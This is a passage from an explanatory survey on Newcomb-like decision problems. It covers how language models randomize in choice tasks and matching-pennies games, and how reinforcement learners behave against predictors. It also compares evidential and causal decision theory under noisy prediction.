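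Foster then offered a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. A model could, for example, choose the first letter if the number was below 0.25. The model still decided whether to use the tool and what to do with the result. All six models used it in nearly every decision of this task, and their errors fell to almost zero.

| Model (with reasoning) | Average error without the tool | Average error with the tool | Error expected from perfect randomizing |
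|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 points | 2.1 points | 2.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The last column isn't zero because even a perfect randomizer's frequencies vary by chance. They vary more for the commercial models, which Foster tested fewer times. Without the tool, the errors are about as large as they would be if the models didn't randomize. A model that always chose the likelier letter would have an average error of at least 15.4 points across these nine probabilities, with the exact figure depending on what it did at 50%.

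Showing the models their earlier choices was a poor substitute for the tool. Five of them came close to an even split when the stated probability was one half, but they did it by switching letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma's ten-choice sequences contained each letter exactly five times. Independent draws would produce that even split in about 12 of the 48.

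### Randomizing in a game

A model that can randomize on request may still not do so when it would help. Foster's second task was a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. With a base prize of $10, the version with the largest top prize had these payoffs, with Row's first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
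|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other indifferent. Column earns the same from Left and Right only if Row plays Top half the time, and Row earns the same from Top and Bottom only if Column plays Left one time in eight. Raising Row's top prize should therefore change how often Column plays Left but not how often Row plays Top.

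Without the tool, reasoning models in Row's role chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time at these payoffs. In an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt, 96% of people chose Top. Playing this way costs Row money if Column expects it. A Column player who knows that Row will play Top can play Right and earn $20, compared with $15 in equilibrium.

Foster read a random sample of 68 replies. In all 48 from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku playing Column, the model computed the equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single action. Yang and Zhang had seen the same thing in a biology task, where five models correctly calculated that they should answer "A" 40% of the time but almost never gave that answer.

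Access to the random-number tool helped the models that used it. Haiku used it in nearly every decision, and Luna in 85% of decisions when Row's top prize was above its lowest level. An opponent who studied half of either model's choices couldn't reliably profit from the other half. Such an opponent could still earn 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium against Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron. Gemma used the tool in only 7% of its decisions at the higher prizes, though it had used the tool every time in the first task. Nemotron usually used the tool, but as Column it still played Left and Right in the wrong proportions.

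These figures are averages over both roles and all the payoffs, for an opponent who learned only from one model's choices in the same experiment. Foster thinks experience with one copy of a model could help someone exploit other copies if their behavior stays stable. He didn't test whether it stays stable or whether opponents would learn to exploit it.

A model can play each action at close to its equilibrium frequency and still be predictable. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models play 50 rounds of ordinary matching pennies against copies of themselves and each other. When asked for an immediate choice at a temperature of 0.7, the three larger models played heads and tails about equally often, as they should, but they mostly alternated, so an opponent who notices the pattern can win nearly every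 round. Foster cites the paper, under an earlier title, as finding that models settle on nearly pure actions, but in the revised version only the smallest model drifts that way.

When each of the larger models played against itself at temperature zero, the two copies alternated between their options in time with each other. With two of the models, the player whose goal was to match won all 50 rounds. The losing player was given the full record of earlier rounds and the goal of mismatching, but kept alternating. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also describe a coordination game in which two players want to choose the same event but prefer different ones. At temperature zero, two copies of Qwen2.5-32B alternated out of step, so they never chose the same event in 50 rounds and earned nothing. At a temperature of 0.7 they usually coordinated. Copies at temperature zero may therefore be highly correlated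 without always making the same choice, because each copy has a different role and sees a slightly different prompt.

### How to estimate p

An estimate of p should come from many runs, each in a fresh conversation with the exact prompt and temperature the model will face. An estimate near one half has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points with 120 runs and about 4.5 points with 480. If the model one-boxes in all 480 runs, it might still two-box up to about 0.6% of the time. A 0.6% rate would reduce its expected winnings by about $6,200 against a predictor who runs one sampled copy.

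The next step is to vary the wording and the order of the options, and to estimate p separately for each version. Foster found that when Row's payoffs made Top and Bottom equally attractive, Gemma chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies it gave after reasoning. Each action came first in half the prompts, so its overall frequency was 50%, yet anyone who had seen the prompt could have predicted every choice. The order had a smaller effect on Gemini. When asked to choose a particular letter half the time, it chose that letter in 35% of replies if the letter came first and 67% if it came second. A predictor who uses the order can be right about 66% of the time, compared with about 51% for one who ignores it.

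The prompt's wording can matter even more. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, the larger models cooperated in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the actions were called "Circle" and "Square" and the prompt no longer named the game, they cooperated 36% to 52% of the time at a temperature of 0.7. A predictor who tests a copy with a differently worded prompt may therefore measure the wrong p.

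If the model stated the probabilities it was aiming for, we can then compare the estimates with them. A model that writes "I should choose each option half the time" but picks the same one in every run has p = 1 for a predictor's purposes. When the model chooses repeatedly, we should also check whether it alternates between options or fills quotas, because neither pattern can be detected from frequencies alone.

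One can test whether two runs are linked by comparing how often they match to how often independent runs would. With p = 0.88, independent runs should match 79% of the time. If they match 95% of the time, they probably share a seed or some other source of randomness. But this test can't rule out a weak link, and even a weak link can matter to EDT. At Newcomb's stakes, a correlation of 0.001 is enough, and detecting it would take about four million pairs of runs. Finding out how the software sets its seeds is more practical.

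If the model must be unpredictable, as it would against a hostile predictor, it is safest to give it a random-number generator whose output the predictor can't foresee. Yang and Zhang say that models also randomized correctly when explicitly asked to write code for it, though they don't show the data. One then has to check that the model uses the generator when it matters and that its final choice follows the result. When the right mixture is known, Foster suggests giving the model both the probabilities and the generator, since the models he tested carried out a stated mixture much more reliably than they chose one themselves.

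## Checking what a learning agent with random exploration settles on

A program that learns by trial and error has to choose at random some of the time, because it can't find out what an act pays without trying it. This random choice, called exploration, gives even a simple learner a mixed strategy, which a predictor who knows the program can respond to.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study such learners in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program's reward depends on its situation and the act it takes. In the environments they study, the reward also depends on the program's policy, which is the probability it gives to each act. In one example, a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which days those are, so they treat the car the same every day, and careful driving looks well worth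 the extra time. But if cars of that type always drive carefully, other drivers learn to cut in front of them, and some of the benefit disappears.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the large prize is 10 and the small one 5. The predictor follows Aaronson's rule, filling the opaque box with probability p, where p is the learner's probability of one-boxing. One-boxing then pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5, so two-boxing pays 5 more at every p, although p = 1 is still the best policy.

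The problem is much easier for a learner if the predictor foresees the act itself with a fixed accuracy. At 90%, one-boxing pays 9 on average and two-boxing 6, whatever the learner's policy, so the learner only has to compare the two averages. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen report in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that standard learning algorithms settled on the solution that maximizes expected utility. Bell and colleagues think it is more realistic for AI to assume that the predictor knows only the probability of each act, since a program can at least choose pseudo-randomly, and anyone with its source code may be able to work out its odds.

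### Why a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy

The learners in these results estimate the reward from each act, update their estimates after every trial, and mostly take the act with the highest estimate. An "epsilon-greedy" learner takes that act except for a small fraction of the time, when it tries another. A "softmax" learner converts its estimates into probabilities with the same temperature-based formula that language models apply to their scores. Both usually explore less over time.

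If such a learner settles on a policy but keeps trying the other acts, its estimates will become accurate for that policy. If another act were better, the learner would eventually discover this and move towards it, so it wouldn't have settled. Bell and colleagues conclude that it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose acts are all best given that the learner follows it. That means always taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and going to each city half the time in Death in Damascus.

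A learner that stops exploring has more possibilities. It can settle on one-boxing because it never finds out what two-boxing would pay.

Bell and colleagues also prove that at least one ratifiable policy exists whenever small changes in the learner's probabilities make only small changes in its rewards. Without this condition, there may be none. For example, if Death always goes to the likelier city, and to Damascus when they are equally likely, the learner has a reason to change whatever its policy is. Bell and colleagues think the condition is often realistic, because a predictor who can't calculate the exact probabilities can estimate them by running the program several times. The probability of each prediction then changes gradually with p, as it does with Neal's majority vote.

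### A learner that never settles on one-boxing but usually does it

The theorem identifies where a learner can settle, but doesn't guarantee that it will settle. Suppose an epsilon-greedy learner in this Newcomb problem explores on one day in a hundred. After each day, it moves its estimate for the act it took a tenth of the way towards the reward. It currently values one-boxing at 10 and two-boxing at 9.8.

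When the learner next takes both boxes, the opaque box is almost certainly full, so the learner gets 15 and its estimate for two-boxing rises to 10.32. It now favors two-boxing, but the predictor responds to the new policy by almost always leaving the box empty. The next day two-boxing pays 5, the estimate falls to 9.79, and the learner goes back to one-boxing.

It will keep doing this, taking both boxes on only a few days in a hundred, and its average reward stays close to 10. This is consistent with what Bell and colleagues prove about learners whose exploration fades. Such a learner can't keep dividing its days between the two acts in a fixed proportion, because always one-boxing yields 10 and always two-boxing yields 5. Their conditions allow it to one-box on nearly all days without ever settling on that policy.

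The learner's starting estimates affect what it settles on. A learner that values one-boxing at 4 and two-boxing at 5 takes both boxes. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty, so the learner's rare trials of one-boxing almost always pay nothing and lower its estimate of one-boxing further. A learner that reacts too strongly to each reward can also get stuck on two-boxing. If it moved its estimate halfway to each new reward, a single empty box would cut its value for one-boxing from 10 to 5, which could be enough to make it switch.

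### A learner chasing its own prediction in Damascus

In Death in Damascus, the learner gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it meets him. Suppose it goes to the city with the higher estimate 90% of the time and to the other 10% of the time. Death picks each city with the same probabilities. After each trip, the learner moves its estimate for the city it visited halfway towards the reward. One possible run begins like this:

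| Day | Estimate for Damascus | Estimate for Aleppo | Learner goes to | Death goes to | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | Damascus | Damascus | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | Aleppo | Aleppo | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | Damascus | Damascus | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Damascus (exploring) | Aleppo | 10 |
| 5 | 5.75 | 2.5 | Damascus | Damascus | 0 |
| 6 | 2.88 | 2.5 | Damascus | Damascus | 0 |
| 7 | 1.44 | 2.5 | Aleppo | Aleppo | 0 |

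Whichever city the learner favors has an average payoff of 1, and the other has 9. On day 4 the learner finds that Damascus is safe. Damascus is safe only because the learner is favoring Aleppo, so it becomes dangerous again when the learner starts to favor it.

Over many days it visits each city about half the time, just as a fair coin would send it. But Death knows which city it favors on each particular day. It avoids him with probability

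0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18,

for an average reward of 1.8, compared with 5 for the coin. If it explored only 1% of the time, its average would fall to about 0.2.

Bell and colleagues prove that an epsilon-greedy learner that never stops exploring can't settle in this problem, since it always favors one city and the only ratifiable policy favors neither. A softmax learner can do better because it chooses the cities with nearly equal probability when their estimated values are nearly equal. They tested one on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learner reliably found this policy when its temperature fell slowly enough.

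The cooling is probably slow because the learner needs increasingly precise estimates as the temperature falls. To choose Aleppo twice as often as Damascus at temperature T, its estimate for Aleppo must be higher by T × ln 2. That difference is 0.69 at T = 1 but only 0.007 at T = 0.01, where a small error would make it choose one city almost every time.

Slow cooling doesn't always work. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mix, but a softmax learner that comes close to this mix learns to move away from it. They prove that the learner never settles on any policy.

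Bell and colleagues suspect that the same thing happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1, a loss scores −10, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the learner. Always playing the same move would guarantee a draw, which is the best possible result. But a learner that mostly plays rock finds that paper beats its opponent, so it moves to paper, and then to scissors. In five simulated runs, epsilon-greedy learners kept switching moves in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues haven't proved that this continues forever.

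### Training a language model against its own copies

These results cover learners that estimate the value of each act. Developers often train language models differently, by sampling a group of answers and making the ones that score above average more likely. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment of this kind on Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI. Each prompt described a Prisoner's Dilemma between the model and another instance of itself. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1.

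The training scored each answer by its average result against the other answers in a group of 16. Suppose 12 of them cooperate. A cooperating answer meets 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, so it scores

(11 × 1 − 4 × 1)/15 = 0.47.

A defecting answer scores (12 × 2)/15 = 1.6, which is above the average of 0.75, so training makes defection more likely. This happens even though the group would average 1 if everyone cooperated and 0 if everyone defected. Like CDT, the scoring holds the other answers fixed when it compares acts.

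After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On a set of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. When asked whether cooperating in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma is irrational, it answered yes in 18 of 20 replies, up from none before training. The experiment used a very simple environment designed to make the effect easy to produce, and it gives no estimate of how large the effect would be in ordinary training. According to its write-up, training a model directly on the desired attitudes might easily override the effect.

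### A learner that counts only the rewards it receives

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard for learners, and those that meet it do learn to one-box. The learner considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an act and predicts a reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the learner expects to get, the learner must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions. The learner's own estimates also mustn't be too high on average.

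One way to build such a learner is to hold an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the act, pays its bid and collects the reward. A small regular allowance lets even unsuccessful hypotheses bid again eventually.

Suppose the learner faces a perfect predictor with the usual prizes. A hypothesis that recommends one box and promises $1,000,000 gets that amount whenever it wins. A hypothesis that recommends both boxes and promises $1,001,000 gets only $1,000, so it soon runs out of money. The learner avoids the pull towards two-boxing because it never has to estimate what the act it didn't take would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues note that in simple cases such learners generally agree with EDT.

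The guarantee applies only in the long run, and it is weaker when two of these learners play each other. They can learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they can also end up at many other outcomes, as long as each gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself by always choosing the same act.

### How low regret can favor the worse policy

Researchers more often judge a learner by its regret, the amount by which the best single act would have beaten what the learner earned. The usual calculation holds the environment fixed, so it asks what the other act would have paid with the boxes filled as they were. Oesterheld and colleagues show what this does in a Newcomb problem where the rewards depend on p, the probability of one-boxing:

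One-boxing: 1/4 + p/2

Two-boxing: 1/4 + p/2 + p/4

The learner's expected reward is 1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4. Two-boxing is never the worse act, so regret is the expected reward from two-boxing minus the learner's, which is p²/4.

| p | Reward for one-boxing | Reward for two-boxing | Learner's expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
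| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.925 | 0.7225 | 0.2025 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The learner that always takes one box earns three times as much as the one that always takes both, but it has the highest regret in the table and the two-boxer has none. The one-boxer's regret comes from comparing its 0.75 with a reward of 1 that no policy can earn, because a learner would have to take both boxes while the predictor still treated it as certain to take only one.

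The same thing happens with the usual prizes under Aaronson's rule, where regret is $1,000 × p. A defender of CDT would accept this measure of regret as correct. Oesterheld and colleagues find it undesirable to require a learner to minimize the reward it gets. They also describe a variant in which two-boxing pays the same as one-boxing at every p, so every learner has zero regret, although always one-boxing is clearly best.

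### Why Oesterheld and colleagues don't want to assume a private coin

Some problems make low regret impossible without randomization. In one of their examples, a program can take a sure 1/2 or an option that is worth 1 if the program takes the sure 1/2, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic program has a regret of 1/2 either way, because if it takes the sure amount, the other option would have paid 1, and if it takes the other option, it gets nothing and could have had 1/2. If the program instead chooses by flipping a fair coin that the environment can't predict, both options are worth 1/2 on average and it has no regret.

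Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can almost always randomize like this in practice, since an adversary will rarely know everything that determines the draw. They object that a theory of rational choice should assume as little as possible about the problems an agent faces. An agent might lack a private source of randomness, as a language model does when its predictor has its seed, and they think it odd for a theory to depend on such situations being rare. Their standard doesn't require a private source of randomness, and the learner in this example learns to take the guaranteed 1/2.

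### Infra-Bayesian learners

Regret can favor one-boxing if it is measured against the best policy instead of the best act. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* takes this approach for repeated problems with a perfect predictor. An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every hypothesis and averages over them, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner can leave some possibilities without probabilities and judge each policy by the worst of them.

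In the Newcomb model, the learner assigns no probabilities to the forecast. A policy that contradicts the forecast is impossible in this model, so that combination doesn't count as a worst case. The worst remaining result is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. To have low regret, a learner that includes this model among its hypotheses must therefore learn to one-box. It would still need some reason to include a model in which the forecast always matches its policy.

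*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, whose threshold of 0.55 came up earlier, reports tests of a working program that chooses the option with the best worst case. In a simple example, it chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and nothing is known about how the probabilities are set within those ranges. The program chooses the second machine because its payout probability is at least 0.4, while the first machine's could be as low as 0.3.

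For Newcomb's problem, the researchers put $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The program calculates the expected reward for a range of values of p, picks the best value, and draws its act at random using that p. The predictor reads p, and his accuracy R is the same for every p and for both acts, so the probability that he fills the opaque box is a linear function of p. At R = 0.9, the expected reward is $9 for always one-boxing, $5.50 for choosing by a fair coin, and $2 for always two-boxing. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program consistently chose the best policy on both sides of the threshold.

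The test involved planning but no learning, because the researchers gave the program the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how he responds to p. With no uncertainty about the problem, the program's worst case is the ordinary expected reward, so any program that chose p to maximize that reward would do the same. The researchers argue that their program outperforms CDT and reaches the right answer for better reasons than EDT, but they didn't run either in this test, and they acknowledge that EDT would one-box too.

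Choosing among whole policies avoids the cycling in Damascus, because the program can calculate that an even mix is best without first trying each city. A learner that isn't told how the predictor responds would have to estimate the reward from each policy rather than from each act. Bell and colleagues mention early work on learning such estimates in ordinary environments, and say it is not yet clear how practical the approach is.

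## Judging whether noise removes the disagreement in practice

Nozick thought people would disagree about Newcomb's problem only if the predictor was almost certain to be right. In 1969 he presumed that if the predictor were right just 60% of the time, "each of us would choose to take what is in both boxes". Neal quotes this remark but thinks many people would take only one box.

Neither of them has data from people facing that accuracy. Neal points out that philosophers often discuss a predictor who is right 90% of the time, and that Ahmed calls such a predictor "highly accurate", but 90% is far above 60%. Most of Shafir and Tversky's subjects took one box, but they believed they faced accuracies of 92% and 83%.

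### From 60% to 99%

Nozick's guess suggests an argument against one-boxing. Suppose two-boxing is right at R = 0.6, and R then rises gradually to 0.99. At every step the predictor has already filled the boxes and the chooser can't affect them, so it is hard to see where one-boxing could become right. Someone who starts out sure that one-boxing is right at 0.99 can run the same argument in reverse.

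A follower of EDT rejects the starting point because, even at R = 0.6, her expected payoff is $199,000 higher from one-boxing than from two-boxing. A follower of CDT accepts it and takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

Taking two boxes at 0.6 and one at 0.99 therefore fits neither theory. It doesn't fit most compromises between them either. Suppose a chooser has confidence w in EDT and 1 − w in CDT, and weights each theory's figures accordingly. Her gain from one-boxing is

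w × (2R − 1) × M − K.

She takes two boxes at a predictor accuracy of 0.6 only if w is below 0.005, and one box at 0.99 only if w is above 0.00102. To do both, she would have to be between 99.5% and about 99.9% confident in CDT.

She may instead follow EDT but doubt that R applies to her. A predictor could achieve R = 0.6 by being right about a fifth of people every time and about the rest half the time. An EDT follower who is sure that he can't read her should take both boxes. At R = 0.99, he could be guessing about only 2% of people, so it is harder to believe that she is one of them. But even at R = 0.6 she has to be very sure that he can't read her, since EDT recommends one box if she sees more than one chance in a thousand that he can.

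Neal thinks group statistics could give a predictor moderate accuracy, but that reaching, say, 0.9999 would take a simulation, in which case CDT recommends one-boxing. Neal doesn't analyze a chooser who only suspects a simulation. But if she would have an even chance of being the simulated chooser in that case, and would care about the real one's winnings, CDT recommends one-boxing once her probability that the predictor uses a simulation exceeds 0.002. A follower of CDT could therefore take two boxes when the predictor's accuracy is 0.6 and one when it is 0.9999 without inconsistency. What she should do at 0.99 is less clear, because Neal expects finer groups to raise accuracy but doesn't say how far.

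Some arguments for two-boxing don't involve R. Neal describes one by John Pollock, in which the predictor relies on a gene and the chooser can pay $500 to learn which variant she has. Pollock thinks everyone agrees that once she knows, she should take both boxes whatever the result, so he concludes that she should take both without paying for the test. Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem, because once she knows the result, her act is no longer evidence about what is in the box. Changing the predictor's accuracy doesn't help either argument.

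R also doesn't determine which theory's followers end up richer. Sjölander shows that this depends on how much the forecast would change if an outside intervention made the agent follow EDT instead of CDT. If the intervention raised the chance of a full box by more than K/M, followers of EDT would do better. If a predictor with R = 0.99 relies on a gene, switching someone to EDT would lose her $1,000, because the switch wouldn't change her gene. If a predictor with R = 0.6 responds to the theory itself, and fills the box for 60% of EDT's followers and 40% of CDT's, the switch would gain her $199,000.

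### Could anyone face a real Newcomb problem?

Several philosophers have doubted that anyone could face Newcomb's problem in practice. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that no conceivable situation meets everything people naturally take the puzzle to specify. Ahmed called even the 90% version science fiction that no real person will ever face. José Luis Bermúdez examined proposed real-life cases and rejected them all. In 2018 he challenged others to describe a real-life case fully and explain how a rational chooser could come to hold the conditional probabilities it requires.

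Neal responds to the challenge by no longer requiring near-perfect prediction. EDT and CDT conflict even at modest accuracies, which a predictor could reach using the group statistics described earlier. Better accuracy requires narrower groups, which soon become too numerous to measure individually. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a person define more than a million groups, and the predictor would have to observe hundreds of millions of people to learn how each group chooses.

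Neal suggests a shortcut in which the predictor fits a statistical model where the facts and the choice interact only in pairs, which takes 231 numbers. The predictor uses the model to sort people into a few bands, such as those with an estimated chance of one-boxing below 10% and those between 10% and 20%, and then observes a fresh sample to find out how often people in each band take one box. The observed frequencies are sound estimates for the bands even if the model is badly wrong.

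Neal considers it practically certain that biographical facts and crude brain measurements would give an accuracy well above 0.5005. He doesn't expect anyone to try, since it would take a lot of money and mean deceiving many people, but being easy to imagine is enough for his purposes.

The second part of Bermúdez's challenge is harder, because real people know so much about themselves. Neal's definition of a Newcomb problem requires the chooser to believe that R applies to her, at least approximately, whatever else she knows. His calculations include cases where this condition fails. In the most lopsided one, R is 0.7, and the chooser knows she belongs to a group containing a fifth of the population and expects most people to take both boxes. She should estimate the predictor's accuracy at 0.769 if she one-boxes and 0.287 if she two-boxes.

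That isn't a Newcomb problem by Neal's definition, but EDT and CDT still disagree about it. The two accuracies add up to 1.056, so EDT favors one-boxing by about $55,000. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, EDT would favor one-boxing only if the sum exceeded 1.1, so both theories would recommend taking two boxes. Neal's case that the theories conflict in realistic situations is strong when the prizes are very unequal and much weaker otherwise. He also disagrees with Mackie less than it seems, since Mackie had a highly accurate predictor in mind and Neal thinks only a simulation could be that accurate.

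Even a moderate accuracy may be out of reach if the problem itself makes people unpredictable. Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance" problem is an example. The opaque box holds $100 or nothing, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before seeing what she has won, the chooser must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings are:

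| Plan | He forecast one-boxing | He forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet that he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet that he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If she follows CDT and compares whole plans, she rejects both plans that bet on him being right, because each has an alternative that pays $50 more whatever he forecast. But she can't settle on either of the other plans, because he probably forecast whichever number of boxes she leans towards, which makes the other number look better.

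Neal imagines her pressing a button to switch between the two until a hidden timer runs out. Her choice then depends on the exact moment of each press, which could change if she fidgeted or thought about dinner. Without a detailed simulation, the predictor will predict her choice correctly half the time, but the problem requires accuracy above 0.75. Neal concludes that nobody could set up this problem by ordinary means. A predictor might still reach 0.75 with people who don't reason this way, but the problem was meant to test CDT.

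### Voting in a large referendum

Ahmed compares voting in a large election to a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. Neal simplifies the case to a referendum that passes only if more than half of eligible voters vote yes. A purely self-interested supporter has almost no chance of changing the result, but her decision to vote is evidence about whether people like her will vote too.

Suppose a million people are eligible, the policy is worth $1,000 to her, and voting costs her $10 worth of time. As in Neal's example of Alice, treat what she knows about the others as a number of observed choices, half of them yes votes, and her own vote as one more:

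| Observed choices her knowledge is worth | Rise in the chance that any one other person votes yes | Rise in the chance that the referendum passes | EDT's gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.080 | $70 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.025 | $15 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.008 | −$2 |

Her vote is very weak evidence about how any one person votes, but it is the same evidence about everyone at once, so it is stronger evidence about the result. CDT counts only the chance that her ballot decides the referendum. In the middle row, that chance is about 25 in a million, which makes her vote worth two and a half cents, so under CDT she should stay home.

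The disagreement depends on the vote looking close. Suppose her knowledge is equivalent to having seen *a* people vote yes and *b* people not vote yes. Voting then raises the chance of success by the probability of getting exactly *a* heads in *a* + *b* tosses of a fair coin. If *a* and *b are* both 500, this probability is 0.025. If *a* is 400 and *b* is 600, it is less than one in ten billion, and staying home is the better choice under EDT too. A good poll will therefore often make the two theories agree.

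A little concern for others can do the same. Neal cites Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, who showed that voting can make sense for people who care about their fellow citizens, because a larger electorate makes each vote less likely to matter but increases the number who benefit. If the policy is worth $1,000 to each of the million, a 25-in-a-million chance of securing it for all of them is worth about $25,000 in total. If she values a stranger's dollar at even a 2,500th of her own, she should vote under CDT too.

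Neal also describes an election in which a voter is both tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. She supports the liberal candidate, and she thinks her decision to vote is evidence about whether other conscientious people will vote, but not about anyone else. Most conscientious people support the conservative, so her voting would be bad news and EDT recommends against it. CDT probably recommends against it too, but only because voting isn't worth the trouble. Neal finds EDT's reason bizarre. A defender of EDT could reply that her vote is surely better evidence about conscientious liberals than about conscientious conservatives, so voting might be good news after all.

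### Trading with a stranger

When the stakes are more even, ordinary noise can remove the disagreement. Suppose two strangers can each send the other goods once, with no contract and no reputation to protect. Each person's goods are worth $40 to the sender and $100 to the recipient. One trader forecasts whether the other will send her goods, and sends his only if he expects her to send hers. His forecast is right 65% of the time, whether or not she sends them.

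EDT values her options as follows:

Sending: 0.65 × $100 − $40 = $25

Keeping: 0.35 × $100 = $35

Under both theories, she should keep her goods. This is Newcomb's problem with a large prize of $100 and a small one of $40, so the threshold accuracy is 0.7. For an accuracy of 0.65 to be enough, the goods would have to be worth more than 3.3 times as much to the recipient as to the sender. Many everyday trades offer smaller gains. Most also involve a contract or a reputation, in which case sending the goods causes her to be better off and she should send them under both theories.

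### How different kinds of noise affect the choice

If the predictor sometimes guesses at random, the evidence weakens in proportion to how often it does so. At an accuracy of 0.9, the simulated predictor in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* matches the program's own odds of one-boxing 80% of the time and tosses a fair coin the other 20%. If a predictor with R = 0.99 starts replacing forecasts with coin tosses, EDT keeps recommending one box in Newcomb's problem until about 99.9% of the forecasts have been replaced. In the trade between strangers, EDT stops recommending that she send the goods once 59% have been replaced.

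Self-knowledge can make the evidence irrelevant without changing R, but only if it is nearly complete. In Neal's two-group example with R = 0.77, a chooser who is certain that she belongs to the large group, and knows how the predictor treats it, takes both boxes under EDT. If she is only 99% sure, taking one box is still good evidence that she belongs to the small group. Her chance of a full box is 8.2 percentage points higher if she one-boxes, so EDT favors one-boxing by about $81,000. She has to be about 99.99% sure before EDT, like CDT, favors taking both boxes.

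A coin toss that the predictor can't foresee can create a disagreement between EDT and CDT instead of removing one. For example, EDT recommends that the woman in Damascus pay for the toss, and CDT recommends against it.

A language model's random sampling can have any of these effects, depending on how much information the model has about its own odds and whether the predictor can predict the draws.

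### Do language models respond to the stated accuracy?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to vary the predictor's accuracy over a range and measure how language models' answers change. Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems in 2024, and Oesterheld also wrote most of a newer test, DTBench. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, says DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether a model recommends one-boxing. Epoch AI's chart reports accuracy on the 407, which measures how well models reason about these problems but not how their own choices depend on R.

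Informal tests show that models usually favor one box. In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, o4-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did. Two mentioned accuracy, with o4-mini assuming a predictor more than 99% reliable and Gemini citing "near-perfect accuracy". Neither answer shows what the model would choose at 60%, since a model can cite high accuracy as its reason and still choose one box when accuracy is low.

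A follow-up, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, found the same preference in seven models current in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. One of its prompts asked for the model's personal answer to Newcomb's problem, so each model had to supply its own assumption about the predictor. The follow-up also changed one parameter to alter the expected gain from one-boxing. A single change can show whether a model's preference depends on the numbers, but not at what accuracy it would switch.

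A proper test would ask each model about accuracies from 0.5 to 0.99, with at least two sets of prizes. A model that follows EDT should switch to one box just above 0.5 with the usual prizes, but only above 0.7 with prizes of $100 and $40. A model that follows CDT should take both boxes at every accuracy. If a model takes one box even at 0.5, it is probably repeating a familiar answer. Testing for FDT would also require varying how the predictor works, for instance by comparing a prediction based on a gene with one based on a simulation at the same R.
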